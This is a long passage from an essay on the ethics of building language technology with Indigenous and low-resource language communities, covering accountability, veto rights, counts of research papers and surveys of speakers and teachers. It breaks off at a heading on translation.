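Beneficence is much more demanding than cognizance. It requires a researcher who plans to build a speech recogniser, but learns that the council wants a printed dictionary, to help with the dictionary, find someone who can, or go home. A student can satisfy cognizance by doing all the reading and still take the recordings away.

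Schwartz draws partly on medical ethics, whose standard principles are autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. His list of obligations keeps beneficence and non-maleficence, and includes accountability, which serves much of the same purpose as autonomy. It has no counterpart to justice, the principle doctors use to divide scarce treatment among patients. His obligations therefore cover how researchers should treat a community they work with, but not how they should choose between communities.

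### Who can judge the work, and who can stop it

Accountability means having to answer to a named body that can judge the work and act on its judgement. Schwartz compares the community's governing body to a government funder such as the US National Science Foundation, which can reject a proposal or refuse the next payment. Most communities lack these powers. A researcher who only sends a village council a yearly report has consulted it but isn't accountable to it.

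Someone also has to decide which body the researcher answers to. Schwartz writes of "sovereign" governing bodies, which fits Alaska fairly well because the United States recognises tribal governments there. Even so, and although Gambell has only several hundred inhabitants, he thanks the leadership, councils and boards of the Native Village of Gambell, the corporation Sivuqaq Inc, the local schools, the school district, a language archive and the City of Gambell. A researcher there might reasonably ask the tribal council for permission to record and ask the teachers whether a reading program is any good, but should settle who decides what before the council and the teachers disagree.

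The body then needs goals specific enough that it can tell if the project fails to meet them. "Support the language" is too vague. If the goal is a searchable collection of the elders' recordings that works offline in the school by June, a council can say in July whether the researcher has delivered it.

Finally, the council needs something it can withhold from the project. A funder could release each payment only after the council approves the previous stage, or the council could keep the recordings on its own machines and lend them out. If the council refuses before anyone records, the researcher loses only a plan, but once the data is public, strangers already have copies and a refusal doesn't change the models trained on them. The council therefore needs a chance to stop the work before recording, before training, and before release.

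Cooper and colleagues recommend some of this, including agreeing on protocols at the start and giving communities ownership or co-ownership of the results. They also advise researchers to work through representative bodies as well as personal relationships, which helps balance power. A speaker who depends on a visiting researcher for paid work may find it hard to refuse requests.

### Reasons for putting communities first

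People argue for putting Indigenous communities first on grounds of self-determination, repair, fair return, respect and avoiding harm. These reasons create obligations for different people and justify different things.

Self-determination has the clearest textual basis, the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the UN General Assembly adopted (United Nations, 2007). Article 3 gives Indigenous peoples the right to decide their political status and how their economies, societies and cultures develop. Article 18 gives them the right to take part in decisions that would affect their rights, through representatives they choose by their own procedures. Article 31 gives them the right to maintain, control, protect and develop their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including oral traditions and literatures, along with the intellectual property in them.

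These articles strongly support a community's control over recordings of its stories, but they support less than some advocates might want. Article 13 gives peoples the right to revitalise, use, develop and pass on their languages. The word "control" appears in Article 31, whose list of examples includes oral traditions but not languages. A claim to control a recorded creation story is therefore stronger than a claim to control vocabulary and grammar that anyone can learn. Article 18 gives peoples a right to participate in decisions, but not the right to make the final decision.

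The declaration isn't binding in the way a treaty is, and its duties fall mainly on states. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it and endorsed it only in 2009 or 2010. A company that trains a model on recordings from the web has no direct duty under it. But public universities spend state money, and people can have a moral right before any law enforces it.

One argument for putting Indigenous communities first is that they are owed repair for past wrongs. Under Articles 8 and 11 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, states should provide redress for forced assimilation and for cultural and intellectual property taken without consent. The Australian government punished Aboriginal children for speaking their languages, and it can't make up for that by building something for Tamil speakers, even though there are many more of them. Repair is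 therefore a good reason to help a particular group, even a small one. It is less clear what a software company owes if it was founded long after the missions closed, unless it profits from something that others took. Repair also doesn't have to take the form of software. If a community would rather have salaries for ten language teachers, a funder who cares about repair should probably pay the teachers.

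Fair return means that people who supply something valuable should share in what others make from it. Suppose twenty elders record a hundred hours of stories for a language tool. The engineer gets a publication, the company gets a product, and each elder gets an afternoon's pay. Markl, Hall-Lew and Lai (2024) argue in *Language Technologies as if People Mattered* that universities and technology companies in richer countries extract language data for tools that benefit those institutions at least as much as the communities concerned.

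This argument doesn't depend on any view of colonialism, so it isn't specific to Indigenous people. It applies equally to the Kenyan workers who labelled graphic descriptions of violence for a dataset that helped limit ChatGPT's "toxic" output, as Markl and colleagues recount. A generous enough payment might also discharge the debt. And it's unclear whether the return should go to the twenty elders or to everyone whose language they spoke.

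Respect for people as knowers is the hardest of these reasons to pin down. Koch and Giunchiglia (2026), in *Plurification in/of language technology*, argue that adding examples from "other cultures" isn't enough to make NLP culturally plural, which requires several locally grounded ways of knowing. They warn that projects can become extractive when communities only supply data and don't help design the project or benefit from it. Markl and colleagues add that community members should count as experts in their own languages. This modest version of the point is easy to defend, because speakers know which word ending is right, which family a story belongs to, and when recordings of someone who has died shouldn't be played.

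Schwartz goes further. He writes that researchers usually assume, without noticing, that science is value-neutral, and he considers Indigenous philosophies of science centred on relationships equally valid. This second claim attributes one outlook to hundreds of millions of people, and he doesn't explain what a researcher should do when two accounts of the same fact conflict. A project doesn't have to settle that question, because the modest version of the argument is enough to justify requiring that speakers help decide what to build and what counts as an error.

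Everyone has a duty to avoid harm, but colonial history makes some harms more likely in Indigenous communities. A researcher who doesn't know that a ceremony is secret may publish it. A poor text generator may also do more damage in a small language, because learners have few correct sentences to compare with its mistakes. These risks are good reasons to ask a community first, but they don't give it a claim to any benefit, since a researcher who never works with the community also avoids these harms.

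### Three meanings of "first"

Depending on which of these reasons people have in mind, they may mean different things by "first".

Putting a community first can mean giving it a veto, so that nobody uses its recordings or works with its members on the language without its agreement. Self-determination and the avoidance of harm support this. It can also mean giving the community first claim on benefits, so that a project produces something useful for the community before it produces anything for outsiders. Fair return supports this most directly. Or it can mean giving the community's interests extra weight, so that a gain to the community counts for more than an equal gain to other people, but a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh it. People might defend the extra weight as repair, or because the community is worse off.

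Much depends on what "first" means, as a hypothetical funding choice shows. A foundation has $1 million and two applicants. One would improve speech recognition in a language with 75 million speakers, saving 750,000 of them an hour a year each. The other would build a searchable collection of elders' recordings in a language with 2,000 speakers, at the request of their council, and 400 people would each use it for 25 hours a year. Only the smaller group is Indigenous. If we crudely count an hour saved and an hour of use as equally valuable, the speech recognition project would provide 750,000 hours of benefit a year and the collection 10,000.

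A veto does almost nothing to resolve this case, because the council has already agreed and has no reason to use one. If it had refused, the foundation would have had only one applicant. The council can't use a veto to obtain the money or to block work on someone else's language.

A first claim on benefits could apply within each project or to the foundation's whole budget. Within a project, it means the collection has to work for the community before a linguist publishes from it, but that doesn't determine whom the foundation should fund. Across the budget, it means the foundation pays for the collection even though the other project would produce 75 times as many hours, and would still do so if it were 7,500 times as many. Few people would accept a priority with no limit, and the premise that Cooper and colleagues state doesn't require one.

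Extra weight turns the choice into a calculation. If an hour for the smaller community counts $w$ times as much as an hour for the larger one, the foundation should choose the collection when

$$10{,}000 \times w > 750{,}000,$$

which means that $w$ has to be more than 75. Somebody who thinks the smaller community's hours matter three times as much should still fund the speech recogniser.

The answer changes a lot if the collection costs only $100,000. The foundation can then fund it and spend the other $900,000 on the recogniser, so it gives up only what the last $100,000 of the recogniser's budget would have bought. If that would have been finishing touches worth 20,000 hours, splitting the money is better whenever $w$ is above 2. If every dollar spent on the recogniser is equally productive, the last $100,000 buys 75,000 hours and $w$ has to be above 7.5.

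Hours are a poor measure of what it means for a child to hear her great-grandmother's voice, so these figures deserve only limited weight. But they suggest that giving small communities moderate priority can justify small grants, even when it can't justify giving them all the funding. It seems right for a community to have a veto over the use of its own recordings, first claim on the results of work on its language, and extra weight in decisions about public budgets. The veto is fairly easy to defend, but advocates go wrong if they treat a defense of it as proof that a community has first claim on a budget.

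### Greater benefit elsewhere

A critic could accept all this and still object that money for 2,000 people leaves less for millions who may also be poor. One reply is that companies will often build for 75 million speakers without a grant, which is a reason to spend public money where there is no market. That reply works when speakers have money to spend, but less well for Bhojpuri, which has tens of millions of speakers and very little labelled data. A Bhojpuri speaker who can't read might gain more from a speech recogniser than a Kunwinjku speaker who already uses English or another contact language at the clinic.

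Putting Indigenous people first can mean serving large groups as well as small ones. Work on Zulu or Igbo, for example, fits this priority and can serve millions of people.

The objection doesn't work against the veto. A benefit to the majority doesn't usually entitle anyone to take a minority's property, and a large company's wish to cover one more language is a weaker reason than most. The objection does work against giving Indigenous communities a first claim on whole budgets. I can see no good reply to it that doesn't reduce that claim to giving their needs extra weight.

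### Who speaks for a community

Members of a community disagree about technology as much as anyone else. Elders may want to keep recordings private while teachers want them online. Markl and colleagues think communities should decide whether and how developers use their languages, but they admit that this kind of collaboration is slow and likely to involve disagreement and discomfort.

Colonial history is a reason to be careful about who consents on a community's behalf. In *A decolonisation that dare not speak its name*, Hull (2023) describes how British administrators in Africa governed through paid "traditional" chiefs. They picked chiefs for their subservience and backed them with newly written "traditional" laws, many of which people had long regarded as obsolete. The chiefs disposed of the community's land and represented people who had no vote. A company that needs a signature has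 a similar incentive to find a cooperative leader and treat that leader's agreement as the community's consent.

On paper, Article 18 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives Indigenous peoples the right to choose their own representatives. Article 33 gives them the right to decide the structure of their own institutions, so a visiting engineer should not try to redesign a community's council. The engineer can still ask several people who has authority over what, explain the terms openly, get each speaker's consent as well as the council's, and begin with steps that the community can reverse. Where several communities share a language, as Cree communities do, each can control its own recordings, but one council's agreement or refusal doesn't bind the others.

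A council elected by residents may overlook speakers who live outside their communities, including the 60,000 students Williams hoped technology might reach. Under Article 14 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, children living outside their communities should have access, when possible, to education in their own language and culture. A project can therefore count speakers who live elsewhere among the people it serves, though whether they also take part in its decisions depends on the community's membership rules.

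Individual speakers may also want technology that their leaders reject. Suppose a council rejects all AI tools and a young woman wants to dictate messages in her language. The declaration protects individuals as well as peoples. Article 16 includes a right to access non-Indigenous media without discrimination, and Article 46 requires respect for everyone's human rights. The council has a good case for keeping the elders' recordings out of a commercial model, but a poor one for stopping her from using a keyboard or writing what she likes. It is harder to decide whether she may give a company a thousand hours of her own speech to build a synthetic voice, because the product will affect other speakers. Neither the declaration nor Schwartz's obligations clearly settle that question.

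### The cost of staying away

Schwartz concludes that "it is better to not engage than to cause harm", and that no reason for research is good enough to justify harm. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly all work with Indigenous communities, because any recording project takes up elders' time and may start an argument about who speaks properly. Doctors, whose motto "do no harm" he borrows, accept the injury of surgery when the patient agrees and the likely benefit is large enough.

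The rule also leaves out the harm of doing nothing. If a language has five fluent speakers, all over eighty, a team that spends three years perfecting its agreement may find nobody left to record. When people couldn't type Williams's language on a computer, her community had a problem even though no researcher had mistreated anyone.

In Schwartz's defence, he is addressing outsiders, who tend to overrate their own usefulness, and he cites Linda Tuhiwai Smith's complaint that researchers told Indigenous people what they already knew and proposed things that wouldn't work. Staying away is a sensible default for researchers who haven't been invited. But once a community has asked for help, its members should be the ones to weigh the risks, including the risk of delay. A researcher who refuses in order to protect them is making the decision for them, which accountability was supposed to prevent.

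### De Swaan on linguistic sentimentalism

The Dutch sociologist Abram de Swaan doubts that outsiders should try to keep small languages in use. In *Endangered languages, sociolinguistics, and linguistic sentimentalism* (2004), he rejects the comparison between languages and dying species, arguing that languages disappear because their users abandon them, usually for a more widely spoken one. He also denies that more languages mean more cultural diversity, or that treating language groups equally reduces the inequality between and within them.

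Other scholars share parts of this view. LINGUIST List's *Sociolinguistics*, a review of a 2007 book edited by Alexandre Duchêne and Monica Heller, describes a chapter on endangered-language campaigns whose publicity seems to put languages before speakers. The linguist Salikoko Mufwene asks colleagues to look further back than the past 400 years of European colonisation, because languages have probably competed since agriculture began.

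This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to save a language regardless of what its speakers want, but much less so for Cooper and colleagues, who put communities before languages. If parents would rather have better English teaching than a chatbot in their own language, an accountable project should accept that.

But "abandon" is a misleading word for what happened to many Aboriginal languages. Children had their mouths washed with soap for speaking them, so they weren't freely choosing a more useful language. Even people who give up a language for good economic reasons may later regret it, or their grandchildren may want it back. De Swaan may well be right that technology in a small language won't make its speakers any richer, but it is up to them to decide whether they want it for other reasons.

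### Táíwò on agency

In *Against Decolonisation* (2022), the Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò wants scholars to stop talking about decolonisation in most areas. He separates two uses of the word. "Decolonisation₁" means turning a colony into a self-governing country, which he supports. "Decolonisation₂" means requiring a former colony to give up every idea, institution or practice, including linguistic ones, that has any trace of the colonial past. He thinks this requirement denies the agency of the formerly colonised, as if they couldn't take something from the colonisers and make it their own. One of his counterexamples is jùjú, a Yorùbá popular music that uses electric guitars and accordions.

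He does care about language. When students from Dahomey, now Benin, visited his school in Nigeria, the two groups practised French and English on each other for a week before they discovered that nearly all of them spoke Yorùbá. But he wants anyone who blames colonialism to show exactly how it explains the case at hand and why that explanation is better than the alternatives. Jeyifo (2021) applies a similar thought to language in *English is an African Language* and calls on Africans to accept English as one of their own languages.

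Examples from language technology support Táíwò's argument. Williams's community designed its spelling around a typewriter, which nobody could reasonably call a failure to decolonise. A critic who told Kunwinjku speakers that speech recognition was too western for them would be making the mistake Táíwò describes.

Táíwò's reviewers answer that few of the thinkers he discusses make it. Hull points to the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, who proposed examining ideas that arrived under colonial rule and keeping or rejecting them on "independent grounds", whatever their origin. Nyamnjoh (2024), in *Against Decolonization*, agrees that the rigid version exists, but argues that Táíwò can oppose intellectual decolonisation as a whole only because he reduces it to that version. Under Wiredu's approach, a community would ask whether writing or machine translation helps it, and could conclude that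 it does.

Táíwò's argument also depends on the kind of colony. In the book's first chapter, *What, After All, Is Decolonisation?* (2022), he argues that colonisation ended when African countries became independent, and that their later failures are not mainly caused by colonialism. He treats settler colonies as a different case, in which the settlers wanted the land and treated its inhabitants as an obstacle to remove. Australia became self-governing under the settlers, so Aboriginal people never had the independence his argument relies on. His objection therefore applies more directly to Igbo, in Nigeria, than to Kunwinjku, in Australia. A community that decides for itself which tools to accept is also exercising the kind of agency he defends.

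### Tuck and Yang on decolonisation as a metaphor

In *Decolonization is not a metaphor*, Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang (2012) also want a narrower meaning for "decolonisation", but for nearly the opposite reason. They insist that it means giving Indigenous land and life back. In a settler colony, they argue, this means all of the land, and not just symbolically. They complain that education researchers talk of "decolonizing methods" when they mean general improvements, often without mentioning Indigenous people. They count such talk among the "settler moves to innocence", which relieve settlers of guilt while letting them keep the land.

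By this definition, most "decolonial" work in NLP isn't decolonisation. Building a speech recogniser doesn't return land, and a researcher who completes Schwartz's course of reading may feel better without having given anything up. It seems fair to count a language as part of the "life" Tuck and Yang want returned, and handing recordings back to a community as a literal return, but that doesn't make software a substitute for land.

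Researchers can make the case for putting communities first without using the word "decolonial". Self-determination, fair return and the avoidance of harm support it just as well if researchers speak only of consent, control and benefit. Claims made in those terms are also easier to check, because a reader can ask who holds the recordings and whether the community's council could have stopped the project.

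## What counts of research papers show

Some of the critics' claims are about what researchers do, which can be checked against their published papers. More than a decade before the current debate, the American linguist Emily Bender recorded the languages studied in each of the 119 long papers from the 2008 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), in *Linguistically Naïve != Language Independent* (2009). Apart from papers on language pairs, such as those on translation, she found 128 studies of single languages, counting a paper once for every language it tested. English accounted for 81 of them, or 63%. One study dealt with Wambaya, an Indigenous Australian language, and none with an Indigenous language of the Americas.

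Bender's complaint was scientific, not about colonialism. Sixteen of the papers explicitly claimed that their methods would work for any language, but only seven of those tested more than one. A method that works in English may depend on features that other languages lack. For example, a program that predicts each word from the few before it does well in English partly because English has a fairly fixed word order and few word endings.

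Schwartz repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 9,602 abstracts from the ACL's leading conferences and journals between 2013 and November 2021. He examined every capitalized word and picked out the language names by hand. He found no language names in 83% of the abstracts. Eleven abstracts mention an Indigenous language of North America, two mention an Indigenous language of Australia, and one mentions a language of Te Riu-a-Māui, the mostly submerged continent that includes New Zealand. None mentions an Indigenous language of South America.

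Whether these numbers show neglect depends on what share would be fair. If researchers wrote in proportion to the number of speakers, there would be about one abstract for every 800,000 people. Australia's Aboriginal languages together have far fewer speakers than that, so by that measure two abstracts is more than their share. If every language got an equal share, they would have had more than 150 between them. The zero for South America looks too low by either measure, because millions of people there speak Quechua.

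### Papers that name no language

Schwartz assumes that essentially all abstracts that name no language come from papers on English. That is a reasonable guess, but the lack of a language name in an abstract is only indirect evidence. Ducel, Fort and colleagues (2022) tested the guess on full articles in *Do we Name the Languages we Study?* Of 420 ACL articles from 1979 to 2020, 55% named the language they studied. Another 13% had no need to, for instance because they were purely theoretical. The remaining 32% should have named a language but didn't. In about a third of those, the annotator could identify the language from a dataset the article used, and it was always English. The assumption therefore held wherever the annotator could check it, but the language remained unknown in about a fifth of all the articles.

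Schwartz's method has a second weakness, which matters more for Indigenous languages. Authors who test a system on a hundred languages often give only the number in the abstract, so his count would miss any Indigenous languages among them. Such coverage can be very thin, though. One paper on 101 languages described them all in a single table.

His count also leaves out workshops and specialist conferences, where much of this work appears. *NLP Progress in Indigenous Latin American Languages* (2024) found papers on several tasks for Quechua, Nahuatl, Aymara, Guarani and Shipibo-Konibo, but most of the languages it covered had only one paper or one task. So people were working on South American languages during Schwartz's period, but their work hardly ever appeared in the abstracts of the most prestigious venues.

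### Who publishes, and from where

The largest count, by Held, Harris and colleagues (2023) in *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP*, covers authors as well as languages. They collected about 58,000 papers published up to September 2022. They assigned each author to a country by the ending of the email address or, if that didn't work, by a country name, postal code or university. To find the languages, they searched each paper for language names, gave a language model five of the sentences containing them, and asked which languages the paper was mainly about.

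Over seven decades, institutions in Western Europe and the British settler colonies (such as the United States and Australia) always published more than 60% of the papers. More than 60% of the research was on Western European languages. In recent papers, the range of contributing regions narrows from datasets to new methods to putting systems into use. Europe and the settler colonies have only about a fifth of the world's internet users, but Europe alone produced 60% of the papers at the main conference on language datasets. South American institutions wrote 0.33% of the papers that presented new methods, and African ones 0.28%. Among 97 papers on putting systems into use, none came from South America, Africa or the Middle East. That sample is small, and a company in Lagos, for example, may have little reason to write a conference paper about its product.

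These figures show where institutions are, so a Māori researcher in Auckland and a Yupik researcher in Alaska both count towards the settler colonies' share. The study gives strong evidence that a few rich regions dominate the field, but it can't show how many of the authors are Indigenous.

Held and colleagues also asked whether the field is becoming more diverse, and found that the answer depends on the measure. If $p_i$ is language $i$'s share of all the mentions and $S$ is the number of languages, diversity $H$ and equality $J$ are

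$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{S} p_i \ln p_i, \qquad J = \frac{H}{\ln S}.$$

If 80% of papers are on English and 20% on German, $H$ is 0.50 and $J$ is 0.72. If the split later becomes 80% English, 10% German, 5% Quechua and 5% Māori, $H$ rises to 0.71 because there are more languages, but $J$ falls to 0.51 because English is as dominant as before and the added languages have small shares.

Similarly, diversity in NLP has risen, while equality has not changed significantly since the first ACL proceedings. Counting new languages is therefore not enough to show success, but equality is a harsh test. In the example, Quechua went from no papers to 5% of them, and its speakers might reasonably call that progress even though the equality index fell.

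### Counts from 2023 to 2026

The newest large count gives no sign that English is losing its place. Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026), in *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, used a language model to sort 7,906 papers from leading NLP conferences and review rounds between 2023 and 2025:

| What the paper studies | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 6,152 | 78% |
| Several languages, at least some of them named | 903 | 11% |
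| One language other than English | 350 | 4% |
| Several languages, none named | 333 | 4% |
| No particular language | 168 | 2% |

Chinese accounts for 178 of the 350 papers on one other language. The remaining languages with at least five papers are Arabic, German, Korean, Japanese, Bengali, French and Greek. No Indigenous language is on this list, though a few of the other 72 papers, on languages with fewer than five papers each, may concern Indigenous languages.

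Schwartz's 83% and Barkhordar and colleagues' 78% were measured differently, so the lower figure doesn't show that things have improved. Schwartz counted abstracts that named no language, while Barkhordar and colleagues had a model judge which languages each paper studied, with English as the default when the abstract mentioned a well-known English test. Bender's 63% isn't comparable with either, because her survey counted a paper on 13 languages 13 times.

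Even careful readers often disagree about which languages a paper studies. Gagnier and Kirubakaran (2026) each labelled the same 431 papers for *A Benchmark and Evaluation of Automated Language of Study Extraction*, and they chose exactly the same languages for only 73% of them. Errors of that size can't explain a gap between thousands of papers and two, but they could easily hide a rise from two papers to four.

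ACL venues also cover less of the field than they used to. According to *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), these venues published about 80% of active NLP researchers' papers from 2015 to 2020 but 63% in 2025, as more work went to general machine-learning conferences. A new version of Schwartz's count would need to include those conferences too.

### Whether the gap is colonial, and whether it does harm

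Held and colleagues interpret the pattern as coloniality. The counts fit that interpretation, but they also fit less political explanations, such as the way reviewers treat papers. In 2019, Bender complained in The Gradient's *High Resource Languages vs Low Resource Languages* that reviewers dismiss work on languages other than English as "language specific" without noticing that work on English is too.

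Barkhordar and colleagues searched 15,645 reviews for comments that judged a paper by its choice of language and ignored its aims. Such comments appeared in 14.8% of reviews of papers on a single language other than English, compared with 0.4% for papers on English. The definition explains part of this gap, since reviewers have little reason to remark on the language of a paper on English. Most of the negative comments demanded results in more languages, and nearly a fifth belittled the paper's impact, in some cases because the community was too small. A student who expects such reviews has a good reason to work on English, regardless of her views on Indigenous people.

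Money is another explanation. More than half of the recent papers that mention the specialised chips used to train large models come from the United States and China. China, which was never a Western European colonial power, alone accounts for 29% of papers on new methods. Researchers on Amharic, the most widely used language of Ethiopia, report shortages of data, computers and experts, though Italy occupied the country for only five years. Colonial rule may still explain much of the poverty elsewhere, but separating the two causes would require comparing equally poor countries with different histories, and none of these counts does that.

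A count of papers also can't show that anyone was harmed, because that depends on whether speakers wanted the tools their languages lack. More papers don't necessarily help speakers either. Held and colleagues point out that research on the languages of the Soviet Union grew between 1960 and 1980, and research on Middle Eastern languages between 2000 and 2010, when the United States was in conflict with those regions. The number of researchers based there did not grow to match. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025), a survey of papers on African languages, sorts them by topic, which gives a better idea of the work's purpose. It lists 541 papers under resources and evaluation and 276 under machine translation, but only 22 under education and 10 under "human-centered NLP". These figures are consistent with the complaint that researchers mostly collect data and build standard tools, although topic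 labels are crude and a translation project may involve speakers closely.

### What researchers mean by "low-resource"

Other studies examine the words researchers use. For *The Zeno's Paradox of `Low-Resource' Languages*, Hellina Hailu Nigatu and colleagues found 868 papers with "low-resource" or "under-resource" in the title or abstract. When they labelled 541 by hand, about 65% turned out to be about low-resource languages. Others were about tasks with little data, or about large languages from which the researchers had removed data to simulate a shortage. The team then read 150 of the papers on languages, published from 2017 to 2023, and grouped the reasons the authors gave for using the label:

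1. Social and political conditions, such as a lack of money or the exclusion of a language from schools and government.
2. People and access, meaning too few speakers, linguists or NLP researchers, or speakers without computers and internet connections.
3. Missing products of earlier work, including grammars, standard spellings, datasets and software.
4. Agency, or how much say the community has over what people build for its language.

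Lack of data was the most common reason, but the missing data could be unlabelled text, labelled examples or tests for comparing systems. The sample shows that authors who use the same word may be describing quite different problems, though the team doesn't claim that it gives exact rates for the field.

Joshi and colleagues' ranking of languages by available data puts Cherokee and Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, in the same class. But Cherokee is endangered, with about 2,000 speakers, while Kalaallisut has about 50,000 and is used to teach children at school. Nigatu and colleagues suggest that collecting more text could well help Kalaallisut, while Cherokee needs new speakers more urgently.

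One of the 150 papers also shows that a shortage of data can result from a community's own decision. A team building a synthetic voice for Kanien'kéha, or Mohawk, had 24 hours of recordings. Community members said it would be wrong to use the voices of people who had died, which left about three and a half hours from one speaker. A count of usable data would include only those hours.

### Exaggerated claims of benefit

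Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla (2026), in *Beyond Good Intentions*, examined what researchers promise when they work on these languages. They selected 100 papers by starting from well-known ones, following citations, and searching for words such as "multilingual", "low-resource", "revival" and "decolonization". Two of them read the introductions, and checked the abstracts when something was missing. They recorded each paper's goal, the means of reaching it, and the evidence that the means would work, and used these to identify one or more narratives in the paper.

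| Story | What it involves | Papers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge production | The work will advance research | 99 |
| Explicit pathway to impact | A stated link from a tool to a defined outcome | 85 |
| Vague serving | The work helps a community, but the paper doesn't explain how | 14 |
| Tech solutionism | A tool solves a social or political problem, without evidence | 14 |
| Saviourism or decolonisation | The work saves or revives a language, or helps decolonise | 11 |

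The 85 papers with an explicit pathway count in researchers' favour, but a stated link can still be weak. Ousidhoum and colleagues judged that 42% of the papers relied on poor support, such as anecdotes, unproven threats or the authors' own earlier work. To show that their plans were feasible, 76 papers cited earlier NLP research, while only nine cited an opinion poll, a news report or research from outside the field. A paper might warn that a language is disappearing and present a dataset, but never explain how the dataset would lead parents to speak the language to their children.

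They also took ten papers on several languages or on a low-resource one and paired each with a paper on English or Chinese that tackled the same kind of task. Promises of social benefits, such as disaster relief or less ethnic tension, were more common in the first group, even when the main product was a test for comparing systems. The sample is small, but because the papers were paired by task, the type of work is less likely to explain the difference. Reviewers may be partly responsible if authors who write about small languages feel they must promise more to get published.

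The percentages don't describe the whole field, because the sample wasn't random and the search terms favoured papers with a mission. Readers also can't easily check the judgements, since the paper quotes none of the 100 it reviewed. To avoid shaming junior researchers, it uses satire instead, including an invented project to rescue neglected English speakers.

Its main warning is that the language of empowerment can misrepresent people. Authors who describe a community mainly by its lack of technology, or by the threats it faces, make its members look helpless. Including a community member as an author doesn't solve this, because speakers differ in age, income, schooling and where they live, and one person can't report what all of them want. Involving many contributors has limits too. The number of ACL papers with more than 15 authors rose from 9 in 2019 to 135 in 2025, yet people who first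 published in such a paper hardly ever published again. Some have had little time to do so, but the figure is a reason to doubt that large joint projects reliably launch careers.

### Decolonial papers and the same test

Ousidhoum and colleagues put 11 of the 100 papers in a category that combines "saviourism" with "decolonisation". Only two of the 100 had decolonisation as a stated goal, so most of the 11 presumably promised to save or revive a language, which is the habit that Bird and Schwartz attack. The figures therefore don't show that decolonial critics exaggerate, and Ousidhoum and colleagues cite Bird in support of their own argument.

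Their warning still applies to decolonial papers. They suggest asking whether an author would make the same claim about speakers of English or French and, if not, what justifies the difference. Decolonial writers can often answer well by pointing to the missions that punished Aboriginal children for speaking their languages. Their answer is weaker when the claim is about what speakers want now. Held and colleagues, for example, write that "many communities do not want digital archives or technology for their languages", citing Bird's 2022 paper. Their evidence for other people's wishes is earlier NLP research, the same kind of support that *Beyond Good Intentions* found in 76 of its 100 papers.

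An author who says that speakers don't want technology is speaking for them just as much as one who says they need it. The claim that they don't want it may well be true of some communities, but if it is wrong, it could discourage work that someone had asked for. Either claim needs evidence from the speakers concerned, who may disagree with one another.

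## What speakers, teachers and researchers say when asked

Researchers have put questions to speakers and teachers in Australia, the Americas and Indonesia. The most basic one is what people hope to achieve with their language, before anyone mentions software. Marmion, Obata and Troy (2014), in *Community, identity, wellbeing*, reported on Australia's second national survey of Indigenous languages, in which the organisers of 86 language activities chose their goals from a list of 14. These were the most common goals, along with some about language use:

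| Goal | Share of activities |
|---|---|
| Help people connect with their language and culture | 91% |
| Make the community more aware of the language | 81% |
| Improve Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people's wellbeing | 79% |
| Promote the language to the general public | 74% |
| Increase use of the language in the target group | 70% |
| Increase its use in a particular setting | 65% |
| Increase the number of speakers | 50% |

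Only half of the activities aimed to produce more speakers, so an engineer who judges a tool by whether its users become fluent would miss much of what these organisers wanted. The organisers might consider a searchable set of family recordings a success even if nobody learned to hold a conversation.

When organisers described in their own words what makes an activity work, they most often mentioned community involvement (63% of activities), followed by funding (38%) and access to materials such as dictionaries and recordings (35%). They named lack of money as an obstacle for 49% of activities. Marmion and colleagues also surveyed 288 people and found them largely unanimous in wanting their traditional languages taught in school.

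The sample leans towards groups that already had funding. The federal government helped fund 65% of the activities, partly because the researchers approached every organisation on its list of recent grant recipients. Some groups declined to take part because their funding applications had failed.

### Language teachers in North America

In *Not always about you*, Liu, Hatcher and colleagues (2022) asked 23 language teachers about particular tools. The teachers came from four North American communities with endangered languages. Five were Master Speakers, fluent community members who teach apprentices by talking with them, and most of the others had learned the language as a second language. One of the paper's two lead authors, Crystal Richardson, is Karuk, from northern California.

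Most of the teachers thought every tool on the list could be useful. Only one said no to learning apps, three to software that splits words into their meaningful parts, and four each to speech recognition and automatic processing of video.

Their comments are more informative than these small differences. One teacher who had lived far from classes learned from a dictionary that showed the parts of each word, and could then build new words without looking them up. Others liked video because they could watch an elder's mouth and face. Some thought they might review a speech recogniser's transcripts but would learn more by listening to the recording. One opponent called speech recognition "just a way for linguists to secure funding for themselves" and said it takes money away from communities without creating new speakers.

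That objection is about priorities, which the survey didn't measure. A teacher can agree that a recogniser could be useful and still prefer to spend the money on a class. The Karuk elders whom Richardson recorded wanted something different. One suggested that all the speakers meet to talk at least once a month, which would require transport and a room. The elder's reason was that if one speaker didn't know a word, another would.

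Liu and colleagues explain why the same recogniser might suit one community better than another with a thought experiment about three invented communities:

1. Elephant has about 10 million first-language speakers and a standard spelling. It collects 60 hours of speech in under a year, pays people online to transcribe it, and gets a word error rate below 20%. It wants voice features on phones.
2. Ocelot has about 500,000 first-language speakers and three spellings. With help from a professor whom people trust, it prepares about 100 hours in a few years and gets a similar error rate. It wants mainly to document and teach the language.
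3. Coyote has a handful of fluent speakers, mostly elders, and eight competing spellings. In five years it transcribes 16 hours, of which only six are entirely in the language, and its error rate is just under 40%. It also wants tools for documentation and teaching.

How good a tool needs to be depends on its purpose. A recogniser with a 40% error rate would work poorly in a dictation app, but Coyote could still use it to produce rough transcripts for learners to correct. Coyote can't improve its recogniser much by collecting more data, because the elders need rest and have other work to do for the language.

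Liu and colleagues describe a project in which two linguists asked people in the Cayuga community whether software that splits words into parts would help them, before building it. Teachers said that students already benefited from colour-coded word parts. One linguist then split about 50 words a week by hand while the other trained a program on them. After 262 words, the program scored about 50% on a standard accuracy measure, and the linguists planned to return to the community once it reached about 75%. Cayuga has about 50 elderly first-language speakers, so the program's usefulness will depend on whether teachers use it.

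### Translation in Latin America and Canada

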